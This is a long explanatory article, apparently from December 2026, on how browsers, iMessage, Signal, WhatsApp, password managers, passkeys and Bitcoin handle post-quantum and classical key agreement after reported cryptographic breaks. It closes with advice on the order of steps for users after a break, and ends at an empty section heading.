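Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* announced that Chrome on computers had Kyber on by default from version 124. NIST then made small technical changes to Kyber when it standardised it as ML-KEM, which left the two incompatible. In *A new path for Kyber on the web* (2024), Google explained that Chrome 131 would drop Kyber and offer only ML-KEM, partly because including post-quantum keys for both would make the browser's opening message too big. A laptop still running Chrome 128 may therefore get only classical key agreement from a server that has switched to ML-KEM, even though the laptop had post-quantum protection when Chrome 128 was new.

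Chrome turned this protection on by default later on phones than on computers. *Enable PostQuantumKyber (i.e. ML-KEM) on all platforms by default*, a code change in Chromium, the project Chrome is built on, notes that the feature had previously been on by default only on desktop computers. Cloudflare's list gives version 131 without distinguishing phones from computers, so that number is reliable only for computers.

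Firefox also added post-quantum key agreement in stages. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026), it reached WebRTC, which websites use for video calls, in version 146. For the fourteen versions before that, someone using Firefox on a laptop could load a clinic's website with the protection but have a video call with the doctor without it.

The server also has to support the hybrid, but the page loads normally even if it doesn't. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Key Agreement* is a test page that shows visitors which method their browser just used. A good result means that the browser is ready, not that the visitor's bank is. Apple's *Prepare your network for quantum-secure encryption in TLS* gives network administrators a command that Mac owners with macOS 26 can also use to test a particular server. If the output includes "X25519MLKEM768", the server supports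 the hybrid.

### How two secrets make one key

Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues specify that hybrid in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*.

The elliptic-curve half follows the pattern of the café example. A small version can use ordinary powers instead of a curve, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 17. Both sides start from the number 3. The browser picks 4 at random and sends the remainder of 3^4, which is 13. The server picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3^7, which is 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power of 4, the server raises 13 to the power of 7, and both get 4, while an eavesdropper has seen only 13 and 11.

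In the ML-KEM half, the server generates random bits and sends them to the browser in encrypted form. The browser has published equations with small errors in them, such as 3x + 5y = 14 and 6x + 2y = 4, again using remainders after division by 17. Only the browser has the secret values, x = 4 and y = 7.

To send one bit, the server adds the two equations, which gives 9x + 7y = 1. It leaves the right side alone if the bit is 0 and adds 8, about half of 17, if the bit is 1. Suppose it sends "9x + 7y" and the number 9. The browser puts in its secret numbers and finds that 9x + 7y is really 0. The server's 9 is much closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the bit must be 1. The small errors moved the answer by only one, too little for the browser to misread the bit.

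The real method has hundreds of unknowns, and the server adds errors of its own. The server sends 256 random bits this way, and both sides compute a 32-byte secret from them.

X25519 also produces a 32-byte secret. The browser and server each append the X25519 secret to the ML-KEM secret, making 64 bytes, and put the result through a key derivation function to produce the connection's keys. If even one bit of the input is wrong, the function produces completely different keys.

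The connection stays secret as long as either X25519 or ML-KEM remains unbroken. An attacker who uses a quantum computer to recover the X25519 secret from a recording has only the last 32 bytes of the combined secret. She still needs the first 32, which have 2^256 possible values, and a nearly correct guess helps her no more than any other wrong one. If she breaks ML-KEM instead, she has the first half but still lacks the second.

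The two halves are not completely independent, because they normally use the same random number generator. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if the generator is insecure, a leak through one method can also weaken the other. They also warn against copying the design into other protocols without a new analysis, because its security depends on how TLS includes the whole exchange of messages in its calculations.

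Google announced Chrome's switch to ML-KEM almost two years before Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron (2026) published the general framework, *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, in July 2026.

### Other connections on Apple devices

Safari's post-quantum protection comes with the operating system, so it requires iOS 26 on an iPhone and macOS 26 on a Mac. Owners of older Macs can get this protection from a current version of Chrome or Firefox, if it still runs on their machine.

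On the 26 systems, the hybrid is also on by default for Apple's own services and for apps that use the company's current networking tools, according to Apple's security documentation. This covers a lot of email and app traffic outside the browser. The hybrid requires TLS 1.3, which apps built on an older tool called SecureTransport can't use, according to Apple's page on TLS security. Two banking apps on the same iPhone may therefore have different protection, even if both banks' servers support the hybrid.

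Apple added post-quantum key agreement to several other connections in the same year's operating systems. Its built-in VPN software can use it if the VPN's operator supports it. A Mac can use it for SSH, a way to log in to another computer remotely, and an iPhone uses it with an Apple Watch when both have the new software. Apple also gave app developers tools for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but each developer decides whether to use them.

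Apple keeps a classical method in each of these combinations partly because its engineers have spent years hardening that code. Some attacks work out a key from signals a processor gives off during a calculation, and new code has had less testing against them. A hybrid limits the damage from a mistake in the new code as well as from a mathematical attack on the new method.

Files on a Mac's disk did not need the same upgrade. FileVault, which encrypts the disk, doesn't have to agree on a key with a distant server, and The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Tahoe extends quantum-secure encryption* (2025) says experts still consider it robust. Doubling the key size from 256 to 512 bits, which the same article suggests would make stored data safer still, seems unnecessary. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls the supposed need to double such keys a common misconception,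 because the quantum method for guessing them isn't practical.

### How iMessage renews its keys

Unlike most browser connections, a conversation in a messaging app can last for years. If one key protected the whole conversation, a spy who copied that key once could read everything.

Apple's *iMessage with PQ3* describes the protocol the company introduced in early 2024. Each device stores two public keys with Apple, one for P-256 and one for Kyber-1024, the largest version of Kyber. The sender's phone fetches both and uses them to create the first shared secrets, even if the recipient's phone is switched off.

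After that, the phone uses the current session key to compute a new key for each message, then replaces the session key. It deletes each message key after use. The calculation can't be reversed, so a spy who copies the phone's keys on Tuesday can't work out the keys for Monday's messages. Engineers call this a ratchet, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn only one way.

The spy could still run the calculation forwards and get Wednesday's keys. To stop her, the two phones send fresh elliptic-curve keys with each reply and use them to mix in a new secret that she can't compute from anything she copied. This works against a spy with ordinary computers, but one who records the conversation and later gets a quantum computer could recover those secrets too. iMessage therefore also mixes in a new Kyber secret about every 50 messages, and at least once every seven days.

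If a spy copies the keys once and then loses access to the phone, renewing the Kyber secret limits what they can read to roughly 50 messages, or a week of a slow conversation. The recipient's device has to be online to complete the renewal, but its owner doesn't have to reply, because an automatic delivery receipt is enough. Apple doesn't renew the Kyber secret with every message because each renewal adds more than two kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for the elliptic-curve secret.

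Two analyses support the design of PQ3, the protocol that protects iMessage. Stebila (2024) proved in *Security analysis of the iMessage PQ3 protocol* that it keeps messages confidential against attackers with ordinary or quantum computers, both when a conversation starts and when its keys are later renewed. Apple funded that work. A team at ETH Zürich also checked the protocol with software that verifies security proofs. Both analyses assume that the underlying mathematics is sound, so neither rules out a better attack on lattices.

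The upgrade is automatic, but it depends on every device involved. iMessage encrypts a separate copy of each message for each of the recipient's devices and for the sender's other devices. If a friend still receives messages on an old iPad that can't run the necessary software, the copy for that iPad presumably has only classical protection, and an eavesdropper could read the message by breaking that copy alone.

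iMessage also still uses P-256 signatures to show who sent a message. Apple argued in 2024 that this could wait, because a forger would need a quantum computer at the time of the conversation, and it thought such a machine was many years away. That was reasonable for quantum attacks. The US warning of 2 December makes the delay somewhat harder to defend, since the government did not name the affected methods or say that exploiting the weaknesses would take a quantum computer.

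### How Signal does it

Quarkslab's *Triple Threat* recounts that Signal's 2023 upgrade gave post-quantum protection only to the first key agreement of a conversation. In October 2025, Signal announced post-quantum key renewals as well. Apple's earlier claim that iMessage was the only widely available messenger with such renewals is therefore out of date.

Signal's new system runs alongside its old elliptic-curve one. Each produces a key for the next message, and the app mixes the two into the key it uses. Schneier (2025) writes in *Signal's Post-Quantum Cryptographic Implementation* that the result keeps all the security of the old system and adds protection against quantum computers.

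In *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*, Connell and Schmidt (2025) explain why Signal chose not to send a large key every 50 messages or once a week. The message carrying the key might get lost, or an attacker who controls the connection could recognise it by its size and block it. Either way, the users would keep chatting and never get a new post-quantum secret. The schedule they reject is close to Apple's, though they don't mention Apple.

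Signal instead cuts the 1,184-byte ML-KEM key into 37 pieces and attaches one to each message. It also creates extra pieces, so that any 37 are enough to rebuild the key. Similarly, two points determine a straight line, so a sender can send many points on a line and the recipient can reconstruct it from any two that arrive. To stop the renewal, an attacker would have to block nearly all the messages, which the users would notice.

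The drawback is that renewals can be slow. The reply to the key takes another 34 pieces, though Signal sends much of it alongside the key. In an evenly balanced chat, a renewal probably takes about 40 messages from each person. Busy friends might send that many in an afternoon, but two people who exchange a few messages a month could take a year or more. Connell and Schmidt describe no weekly limit like iMessage's. Signal's engineers also simulated starting several renewals at once. This usually produced new secrets faster, but it exposed more messages if someone broke into a phone, because the phone had to store the unfinished secrets.

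Users don't have to change a setting, but both people in a chat need a version of the app that supports the new system. Their apps check for support in the first messages and use the old system if either app lacks the new one. An attacker can't remove the information used for this check without the other app noticing. After the first exchange, the choice is fixed for the rest of the session.

Signal adds the new protection only when a session starts, and sessions can last for years. Connell and Schmidt promised a later update that would retire every session without it. Until a phone receives that update, a chat that began in 2024 may have less protection than one that began last week.

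Outdated apps should be a smaller problem, because each release of Signal stops working after 90 days. Signal's support page *Re-connect your primary device to continue using Signal Desktop* covers people who use Signal on a laptop but no longer use the phone they registered with. If that phone hasn't connected for more than a year and doesn't support the 2023 upgrade, they have to charge it and install the latest version.

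### What the upgrades leave exposed

A thief with an unlocked phone can read the messages on the screen, however they were encrypted in transit. Spyware that stays on the phone can read them too, and it can copy each new key as the phone creates it, so renewing keys helps only after the spyware is gone.

The upgrades also can't protect encrypted traffic that was recorded before they were installed. If someone copied the traffic from a patient's visit to a clinic's website in 2022, installing iOS 26 or deleting the patient's account now won't protect that copy.

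Backups need separate protection. A messaging app may encrypt a conversation between two phones and then store a copy with a cloud company that holds the key. Anyone who breaks into that company's systems, or persuades it to hand over the data, can read the conversation without attacking ML-KEM. The same is true if the other person in the chat keeps an unencrypted backup.

Classical identity checks have a different weakness. An attacker who could forge a bank's signature could complete a valid post-quantum key agreement with a customer's browser, and the customer would then have an encrypted connection to the attacker instead of the bank.

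Finally, an app can contain mistakes that a proof of its protocol doesn't cover. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) describes flaws that could let an attacker insert messages into Signal conversations. Signal's engineers had checked the new protocol unusually thoroughly and proved important parts of its code correct, but a messaging app contains a lot of other code.

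### All of them depend on lattices

Implicator published its guide too early to cover the contents of the lattice papers. The protections it listed as updated were the ones that use the kind of mathematics Claude had studied. Anyone who read the guide in the afternoon and the headlines in the evening could have concluded that the upgraded products were now the dangerous ones.

That would have been a mistake, because the attack is impractical and these products also use a classical method. The guide's grouping became more useful after the US warning two days later because, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, the undisclosed discoveries do not affect ML-KEM.

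Still, none of these products combines lattices with a different kind of post-quantum method. Cloudflare had already written in 2025 that "we have a lot of eggs in the lattices basket" when discussing a scare from April 2024. The researcher Yilei Chen had announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems close to those behind the standards, but experts found a fatal error after ten days. A similar error is unlikely to overturn the new result, because a computer has checked the proofs.

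If the attack improved, the differences between Kyber sizes might begin to matter. iMessage uses the largest size to start a conversation, but its key renewals, Signal's key renewals and the browsers' default hybrid all use the middle one.

Users can't choose a larger size, but the companies can change these methods through ordinary updates. Google replaced Kyber with ML-KEM in a single version of Chrome, and most people never noticed. Apple can make iMessage renew its Kyber secrets more often without cutting off phones that already support the protocol. Signal designed the check at the start of a chat so it can also introduce a future replacement, though both people would again need an updated app.

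## Protections that still waited on vendors or users

Implicator's second group was WhatsApp, passkeys, Bitcoin and the key wrapping in password managers, all of which still relied on RSA or elliptic curves somewhere. Meta can change WhatsApp by itself, but changing Bitcoin requires agreement among thousands of people who don't share an employer.

### WhatsApp

WhatsApp uses the Signal Protocol, which dates from 2013. Connell and Schmidt note that other large messaging products adopted it too. Signal's post-quantum upgrades don't reach WhatsApp automatically, because WhatsApp runs its own modified copy of the code. In *From Specs to Apps*, Said and Morio (2026) monitored Signal and WhatsApp while they ran and found undocumented differences in how the two apps renew keys.

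WhatsApp (2024) describes the mechanism in a white paper last updated in August of that year. A newly installed app creates a long-term identity key, a medium-term key that it replaces from time to time, and a stock of single-use keys. All are on Curve25519, the elliptic curve behind X25519. The phone keeps the private keys and uploads the public ones to WhatsApp's server.

Suppose Ana writes to Ben for the first time while his phone is off. Her phone fetches his public keys from the server and combines them with its own private keys to get a 32-byte root key. Ben's phone computes the same root key when it comes back online. The two phones then derive a new 80-byte key for every message. AES-256 uses 32 of those bytes as its key and 16 as its starting value, and the other 32 are used to check for tampering.

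An attacker who could work out private keys from public ones on Curve25519 could compute Ana and Ben's root key without breaking AES-256. The key renewals during the chat use the same curve, so the attacker could read a recorded conversation from beginning to end.

She would need the recording first, and WhatsApp adds a second layer of encryption between the phone and its server, using Noise, a framework for building secure connections. Noise has traditionally relied on elliptic curves as well, according to *NoisePQC++* (Ahmed, Gangopadhyay and Zhang, 2026), so the second layer may only give her more work of the same kind.

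WhatsApp also uses Curve25519 for signatures. When a user links a laptop to their account, their phone signs the laptop's identity key. An attacker who could forge that signature could pass off a stranger's device as the user's, but would have to do so in real time and get the device past WhatsApp's servers.

Only Meta can add post-quantum protection to WhatsApp, and it had given no public date. In February 2026, Ristić (2026) described that work as still in progress in *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way, but Falls Short*. Two months later, Meta (2026) explained that it migrates key agreement that someone can record today first, then signatures, and ciphers such as AES last. WhatsApp's chats belong in the first group. Meta had begun to protect large parts of its internal traffic, and it thanked five WhatsApp engineers by name, so people were working on the app. But it does not appear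 to have announced a rollout by early December, and it was not among the eight companies that urged others to hurry.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether WhatsApp has already started, because the white paper is more than two years old and Meta publishes neither the app's source code nor much documentation. Jones (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, had to reverse-engineer part of the app to establish what it guarantees. Said and Morio studied a version of WhatsApp Web from November 2025, but considered an attacker able to break elliptic-curve key agreement only in their analysis of Signal. This suggests that WhatsApp Web had no post-quantum protection at the time, but doesn't prove it. Analyzing the app from outside is still feasible. Said and Morio needed three person-weeks to model WhatsApp Web, connect their monitoring tool and run the experiments.

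Meta seems to face few outside obstacles, since ML-KEM is a finished standard and Signal has published its design. Meta says it prefers hybrids, citing SIKE, a candidate post-quantum method that researchers broke late in NIST's selection process.

If two billion users each kept a hundred single-use keys on the server, elliptic-curve keys would take about 6 terabytes and ML-KEM-768 keys about 240, which is still a reasonable amount of storage. Old phones are probably a bigger problem, since both people in a chat need an app that supports the new method.

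### Password managers

A password manager keeps its user's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. The vault's encryption doesn't use public-key cryptography. The program encrypts the contents with a cipher such as AES under a random vault key, and it derives another key from the master password by a deliberately slow calculation. A thief who copies the vault has to guess the password, and a quantum computer would help only a little. 1Password (2026) combines the password with a Secret Key, a long random code stored on the user's devices, which makes guessing hopeless even if the password is weak.

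Sharing is harder. If Ana wants Ben to see the household accounts, her app can't encrypt the vault key with his master password because it doesn't have that password. It uses Ben's public key instead, and his app decrypts the vault key with his private key. This is the key wrapping that Implicator referred to. Recovery in a family or company account can work the same way, with another copy of the vault key encrypted for the administrators so that they can restore access for someone who forgets their password.

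An attacker who took the wrapped keys from the company's server and broke the public-key method could open a shared vault without guessing anyone's password.

Even a 1Password vault that nobody shares can be vulnerable, because the app wraps the vault key with the owner's public key even when the owner is the only user. Researchers at ETH Zürich examined this layer in 2026. Their paper says that the lack of checks on public keys affects "the confidentiality of the entire vault" as well as sharing, according to a passage that Towaway posted on 1Password's forum under *Swiss research identifies possible high-impact weakness*.

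Their attack is different because it involves a malicious server and does not require breaking RSA. According to Ristić, 1Password replied that the research had found no new attack vectors in its products. But the research does confirm that the whole vault depends on the public-key layer. Other password managers build this layer differently, so a break might expose everything in one product and only the shared items in another.

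Implicator was right about the wrapped keys, though 1Password had already added hybrid key agreement to its web app in the spring of 2026. 1Password (2026) says this works automatically in browsers such as Chrome and Firefox. With it, someone who records the connection can't later extract the wrapped keys by breaking elliptic curves alone, but the copies on 1Password's servers are unchanged. 1Password called the change a first step and promised news as it migrates other parts of its infrastructure, but by early December it had apparently not published a date for updating the wrapped keys.

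Replacing the RSA-wrapped keys should be relatively easy, because the app only has to wrap the small vault key again and can leave the vault as it is. A company where ten people each have access to twenty vaults has 200 wrapped keys, which take up about 51 kilobytes with RSA-2048 and less than 230 kilobytes with ML-KEM-768. The app's maker has to write the update, and users have to install it on every device.

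An update can't protect vaults that have already been stolen. In 2022, thieves copied encrypted customer vaults from LastPass, another password manager. If a thief has both a vault and its old wrapped key, rewrapping the key on the server doesn't protect the stolen copy, and the owner would have to change the passwords inside. In that respect, a wrapped key is more like recorded key agreement than a signature, which makes it one of the more urgent items on Implicator's list.

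### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a digital signature. When a user creates one, her phone generates a pair of keys for that website, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number, the user confirms with her fingerprint or face, and the phone signs the number. Most passkeys sign with P-256, the elliptic curve that Chrome will soon reject in certificate authorities' keys.

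Passkeys are no longer niche. WhatsApp has offered them since 2023, and the title of *How WhatsApp Upgraded to Secure, Seamless Sign-In for 1 Billion Users* (Arora, Agyemang and Manuja, 2026) suggests the scale. WhatsApp also announced in 2025 that users could protect their encrypted backups with a passkey, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp to Add Support for Passkey-Encrypted Backups* (2025).

A thief who steals the user database of a website that uses passkeys finds only public keys, which are normally useless to him. If he could compute the private keys from them, he could log in as any user in the database. Recordings of old logins would not help him, because the site sends a new random number to be signed each time. Upgrading passkeys is therefore less urgent than upgrading WhatsApp's key agreement.

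The basic design of passkeys has room for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, because a website tells the device which methods it accepts and the device chooses one it supports. The FIDO Alliance and the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintain the passkey standards, still have to settle the details. Browser makers, phone makers and websites then have to support the new method. Users also need a new passkey for every account, because nobody can convert an elliptic-curve key into an ML-DSA key. The website must then delete the old passkey, or a forger could still use it.

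Hardware is the hardest part to change. Some passkeys have a private key that never leaves the phone, though MacRumors writes this of passkeys in general. Apple and Google also offer passkeys that they copy, in encrypted form, between a user's devices, and a software update may be enough to change those.

A security key, the small USB device some people use to log in, makes signatures inside its own chip so that malware on a laptop can't steal the private key. Some manufacturers also make the chip's program impossible to change, because an attacker could otherwise install one that leaks the key. This also prevents the manufacturer from adding ML-DSA later, so the owner has to buy a new device. Even a chip that accepts updates may have too little memory for ML-DSA's larger signatures.

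The small chips in security keys can produce post-quantum signatures if they are designed for it. In 2023 Google released experimental software for a security key that combined an elliptic-curve signature with Dilithium, the method that became ML-DSA. But a company that buys ten thousand security keys in 2027 might have to replace them all a few years later. For much the same reason, Meta's ranking puts signature systems with keys fixed in hardware ahead of those that a software update can repair.

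There appears to have been no common deadline for replacing passkeys by early December 2026. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced deadlines for their own systems, but none of them can replace a customer's physical security key.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin's ledger, which anyone can download, lists amounts of bitcoin and the condition for spending each one. The condition is normally a signature made with a particular elliptic-curve private key, so whoever has that key can spend the bitcoin. Someone who could compute the private key from the public key could send the bitcoin to themselves, and there is no bank to reverse the payment.

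An attacker needs the public key first, and it isn't always visible. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a fingerprint of the public key, a short number from which nobody can practically compute the key. The owner reveals the key when she spends the coins, because other computers need it to check her signature. The payment then takes about ten minutes on average to enter the ledger, and longer when the network is busy. An attacker would have to compute the private key within that time to try to redirect the money.

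Other coins are exposed all the time. In Bitcoin's first years, many ledger entries contained the public key itself, including those for coins that probably belong to Bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Taproot, an address type introduced in 2021, also shows a public key from the start. Spending from any address reveals its public key, so the fingerprint no longer protects money left there or received there later.

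Bitcoin is an exception to the rule that replacing signatures can wait, because a public key that appeared in its ledger in 2010 may still control the same coins in 2035. An attacker with the means can start work on that key at any time.

The post-quantum replacement needs new rules for the whole network. Thousands of computers, called nodes, check every payment independently and reject any that break the rules they run. If one wallet maker started using ML-DSA alone, the nodes would not recognise its signatures as a valid way to spend. Developers have to agree on a design, and enough node operators and miners, who add payments to the ledger, have to adopt it. Otherwise the network could split into two, with different records of who owns what. The Taproot upgrade was fairly uncontroversial, yet it took almost four years from first proposal to activation and required miners to signal support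 in 90% of the blocks they added over about two weeks.

Larger signatures will make agreement harder. A Bitcoin signature and its public key take roughly 100 bytes, and an ML-DSA-44 signature and key take more than thirty times as much. Since the network limits how much data it adds every ten minutes, either fewer payments would fit or the participants would have to agree on a higher limit. Proposals to raise the limit have caused bitter disputes before.

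Every owner would then have to move her coins to a new type of address. For example, if 50 million addresses each needed one payment and the network handled 500,000 a day, the move would take 100 days, even if the network processed nothing else. Some owners have died or lost their keys and will never move their coins. The other owners would have to decide whether to leave those coins open to theft or make them unspendable, which many holders would regard as confiscation.

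Developers had published drafts on both problems. BIP 360 proposes an address type that works much like Taproot but hides the public key until the owner spends. This would protect coins in storage, but not during the minutes when a payment is waiting to be confirmed. A draft by Jameson Lopp and others would first block payments to old-style addresses and, some years later, block spending with the old signatures. By early December, neither proposal was a rule of the network or had a date for becoming one.

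### Which event concerns which protection

None of the four protections depends on lattices, so the lattice papers did not affect them. They depend on RSA and elliptic curves. After the briefing on the undisclosed discoveries, Matthew Prince told people to assume that both methods were at risk. Sabin and Olson point out that these methods help protect private messages, cryptocurrency wallets, web traffic and online banking.

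Someone who had read only about Claude and lattices would therefore have thought Implicator's two groups were reversed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried to prevent this confusion on 3 December. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) told readers that there had been two separate announcements and that one had much larger immediate implications.

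In the table, "undisclosed" means that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries affect the method.

| Protection | Lattice papers, 30 November | Undisclosed discoveries, 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's key agreement | Not affected | Undisclosed; uses elliptic curves, which Prince named |
| Password managers' wrapped keys | Not affected | Undisclosed; 1Password uses RSA, which Prince named |
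| Password managers' vault cipher | Not affected | Undisclosed; Prince did not name ciphers |
| Passkeys | Not affected | Undisclosed; most use elliptic curves |
| Bitcoin's signatures | Not affected | Undisclosed; uses elliptic curves |
| Website certificates | Not affected | Undisclosed; nearly all use RSA or elliptic curves |
| Hybrid key agreement in browsers, iMessage and Signal | Lattice half affected in theory only | Elliptic-curve half undisclosed; lattice half not affected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

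A system's place in the right-hand column does not mean it is broken. A weakness in one elliptic curve does not necessarily extend to another. WhatsApp uses Curve25519, most passkeys use P-256, and Bitcoin uses secp256k1. Chrome's decision to drop P-256 does not establish whether the other two curves are secure.

The government had not said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. If it did, the order of work would stay roughly the same, with WhatsApp's chats and the wrapped keys first and passkeys later. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would remove most of the extra time that passkeys seemed to have. No practical method of that kind was public, but Sabin and Olson quote researchers at Nightingale, an AI research group, who compare one to "handing every internet attacker a large, working quantum computer".

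The replacements would also move the four into the left-hand column. For WhatsApp this is a small concern, because a hybrid would keep the elliptic curve and Meta could change the lattice half in a later update. Bitcoin would be harder to change. If its participants spent four years adopting ML-DSA and someone then improved the attack on lattices, they might need another four years to replace it. They could choose SLH-DSA instead, which doesn't use lattices, but its smallest standard signature is 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA-44's.

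## Advice on what to do first if a practical break came

Implicator's guide also set out what to do if someone breaks an encryption method in use. It advised readers to confirm the alert through a channel they already trust, then install updates, and only then change the passwords and other secrets sent over the broken connection, including on any account that reused them. Nobody had publicly demonstrated such a break by 5 December, so the plan is untested, but the reasons for the order are easy to check.

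### Checking the alert

A false alert can cause a theft that a real break would not have caused. A text message might tell a bank's customers that its encryption has failed and that they must log in through a link to secure their accounts. Anyone who does so gives the thief a password without the thief having to break any encryption. Arntz (2026), in *Tech giants and the NSA urge faster encryption upgrades*, warned readers on 3 December to watch for fake alerts claiming that their encryption is broken. Rumours the previous week had made such messages easier to believe. An official-sounding sender proves little, since scammers even claim to work for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has a guidance page on how to spot them.

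The trusted channel can be the bank's app, the phone number on the back of a payment card or the update menu in the phone's own settings. In *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise*, Scribner (2026) similarly advises people who get a suspicious call to hang up and call back on the usual number, even if the voice sounds familiar, because AI can imitate voices. Checking takes a few minutes, and that delay doesn't add to the risk for traffic that someone recorded last year.

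Checking the news first may not settle much. On 3 December, two sites owned by the same publisher ran conflicting headlines, Tom's Guide's *NSA delivers bombshell warning over ‘significant threat’ to online safety* and TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'*. Official sources were more useful. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the undisclosed discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But he would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. A reader could therefore confirm that the warning was real, but not whether it concerned her bank, her messaging app or neither. She would need to know that before deciding which secrets to change, and would probably have to wait for the companies to tell her.

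The EFF's Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy infer that ordinary computers can break some classical methods, partly because today's quantum computers are too weak to matter. A cryptographer cited in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) goes further, inferring that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He bases this on the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. The security firm Bitsight reads the same list as "a checklist for the inventory, not a claim that any of them are broken". No official source has confirmed either reading. A scam message could quote any of these sources accurately, so a true detail in an alert is no reason to trust its link.

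### Updating before choosing a new password

A user who changes her password sends the new one to the website over a new connection. If that connection still uses the broken key-agreement method, an eavesdropper can work out its key and read the new password as easily as the old one. The user is then no safer than before but believes she has dealt with the problem.

A bank customer who updates her own device may still not be protected, because the bank's server also has to support the new method. She should wait to bank online until the bank says it has upgraded. A browser update may not be available at first, especially if the browser's maker learned of the break when everyone else did.

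If money is already leaving the account, the owner should call the bank and have the account blocked before she looks for updates. Blocking the account doesn't send a new secret over the broken connection, so it doesn't need to wait for an update.

### Which secrets to change

Most websites receive the password itself through the encrypted connection, so changing passwords is the obvious first step. The same connection also carries the token that a website gives the browser after a login, which saves the user from typing her password again on every page. Anyone who reads the token can use the account until the token expires, so the user should also log out on all her devices.

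Users would also have to set up their authenticator apps again after the update. These apps compute short login codes from a secret that the website shows once, during set-up, so someone who recorded the set-up could compute the same codes. Passkeys are safer in this respect because the private key never goes to the website.

An update can't protect data that someone has already recorded. Changing a password makes the old one useless, but a patient can't change a diagnosis that was sent in 2024. Edoardo Persichetti similarly told Paoletto that the danger is greater for information that must stay confidential for a long time than for signing in to a bank.

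### Where other advice agreed and differed

Most of the consumer advice published that week recommended installing software updates. In *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare's Warning Over AI Encryption*, Skinner quotes Portnoy calling updates the main thing for ordinary Americans to do. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* lists the browser, Signal and Tor Browser as software to update. Scribner puts automatic updates on his list for today and compromised or reused passwords on his list for tomorrow. Implicator also puts updates before passwords.

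Scribner also recommends two-factor authentication, passkeys, backups and a family code word. These are sensible, but they mostly protect against stolen passwords, lost files and imitated voices. In a real break, setting up an authenticator app on the first day could be a mistake, because the website might not have upgraded yet. He also tells readers that advanced AI can now exploit the encryption behind almost everything they do, which goes far beyond what the US agencies had said.

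The sharpest disagreement was about messaging. In *Mögliche Verschlüsselungskrise* (2026), a German translation of their post, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy suggest that people consider using only apps with confirmed post-quantum support until the others add it. For now that rules out WhatsApp and RCS, the successor to SMS, although Meta told the EFF by email that it is adding the protection to WhatsApp. Persichetti, by contrast, said that individuals don't have to do anything because they don't design the systems, though he encouraged them to use services with the latest security. He is right about most chats, but the EFF's advice is better for a lawyer discussing a case with a client, because a later upgrade won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

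Updating Tor Browser probably achieves less than updating Signal. Tor Browser has supported the hybrid since version 15.0, but only about 45% of Tor's relays supported it in June 2026. The hybrid also seems to have covered only the outermost layer of Tor's encryption then, while the layers that provide anonymity still used classical key agreement.

National agencies mostly addressed organisations. The NCSC urged them to follow its existing timetable, which Arntz gives as 2031 for the highest-priority upgrades and 2035 for the rest. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Germany's BSI advised companies, public authorities and other organisations to switch quickly and consistently to quantum-safe cryptography. This focus is reasonable because organisations run the servers, but it left households to rely on journalists and campaigners for advice on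 what to do in what order.

### One person and three kinds of break

Nadia, a hypothetical user, banks through an up-to-date browser, and her bank's server supports the usual hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM. She chats with a friend on Signal, and both have the latest version. She also uses her bank password at an online shop whose server supports only X25519. She then confirms a report that criminals have a working attack on a key-agreement method. The table shows what the criminals could read from earlier recordings of her traffic.

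| What has failed | Bank (hybrid) | Signal (hybrid) | Shop (X25519 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only classical methods | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, including the password |
| Only lattice methods | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both | Everything, including the password | Her messages | Everything, including the password |

If only the classical methods fail, ML-KEM still protects Nadia's connection to the bank, but the criminals can read her password in a recording of her visit to the shop and try it at the bank. She should change the bank password first, and can do so immediately because that connection is still secure. Any new password at the shop would be exposed until the server is upgraded, so she should stay away or choose one she uses nowhere else and replace it after the upgrade. If she used WhatsApp instead of Signal, she would also have to change any password she had ever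 sent in a chat.

If only the lattice methods fail, X25519 still protects the bank and Signal, and the shop never used lattices. Nadia would not need to change any passwords that day, and turning off the hybrid would gain her nothing. The German agency BSI says in *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, a chapter of its 2026 security report, that with a hybrid, a break of one method does not immediately compromise the connection. But recordings of Nadia's traffic would no longer be protected against a future quantum computer, and the companies would need to replace ML-KEM quickly.

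If the attack in the lattice papers ever became practical, Nadia would be in the third case instead, because the quantum computer the attack needs could also break X25519.

If both kinds of key agreement fail, the hybrid gives no protection. Nadia has no safe way to send the bank a new password until the bank and her browser's maker introduce a different kind, and the standard for HQC, NIST's backup, is unfinished. Updating before changing the password is still the right order, but the update might be months away. In the meantime, she could ask the bank by phone or at a branch to block online access. She would also have to assume that strangers can read her old Signal messages, and warn the friend she exchanged them with.

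### If signatures failed too

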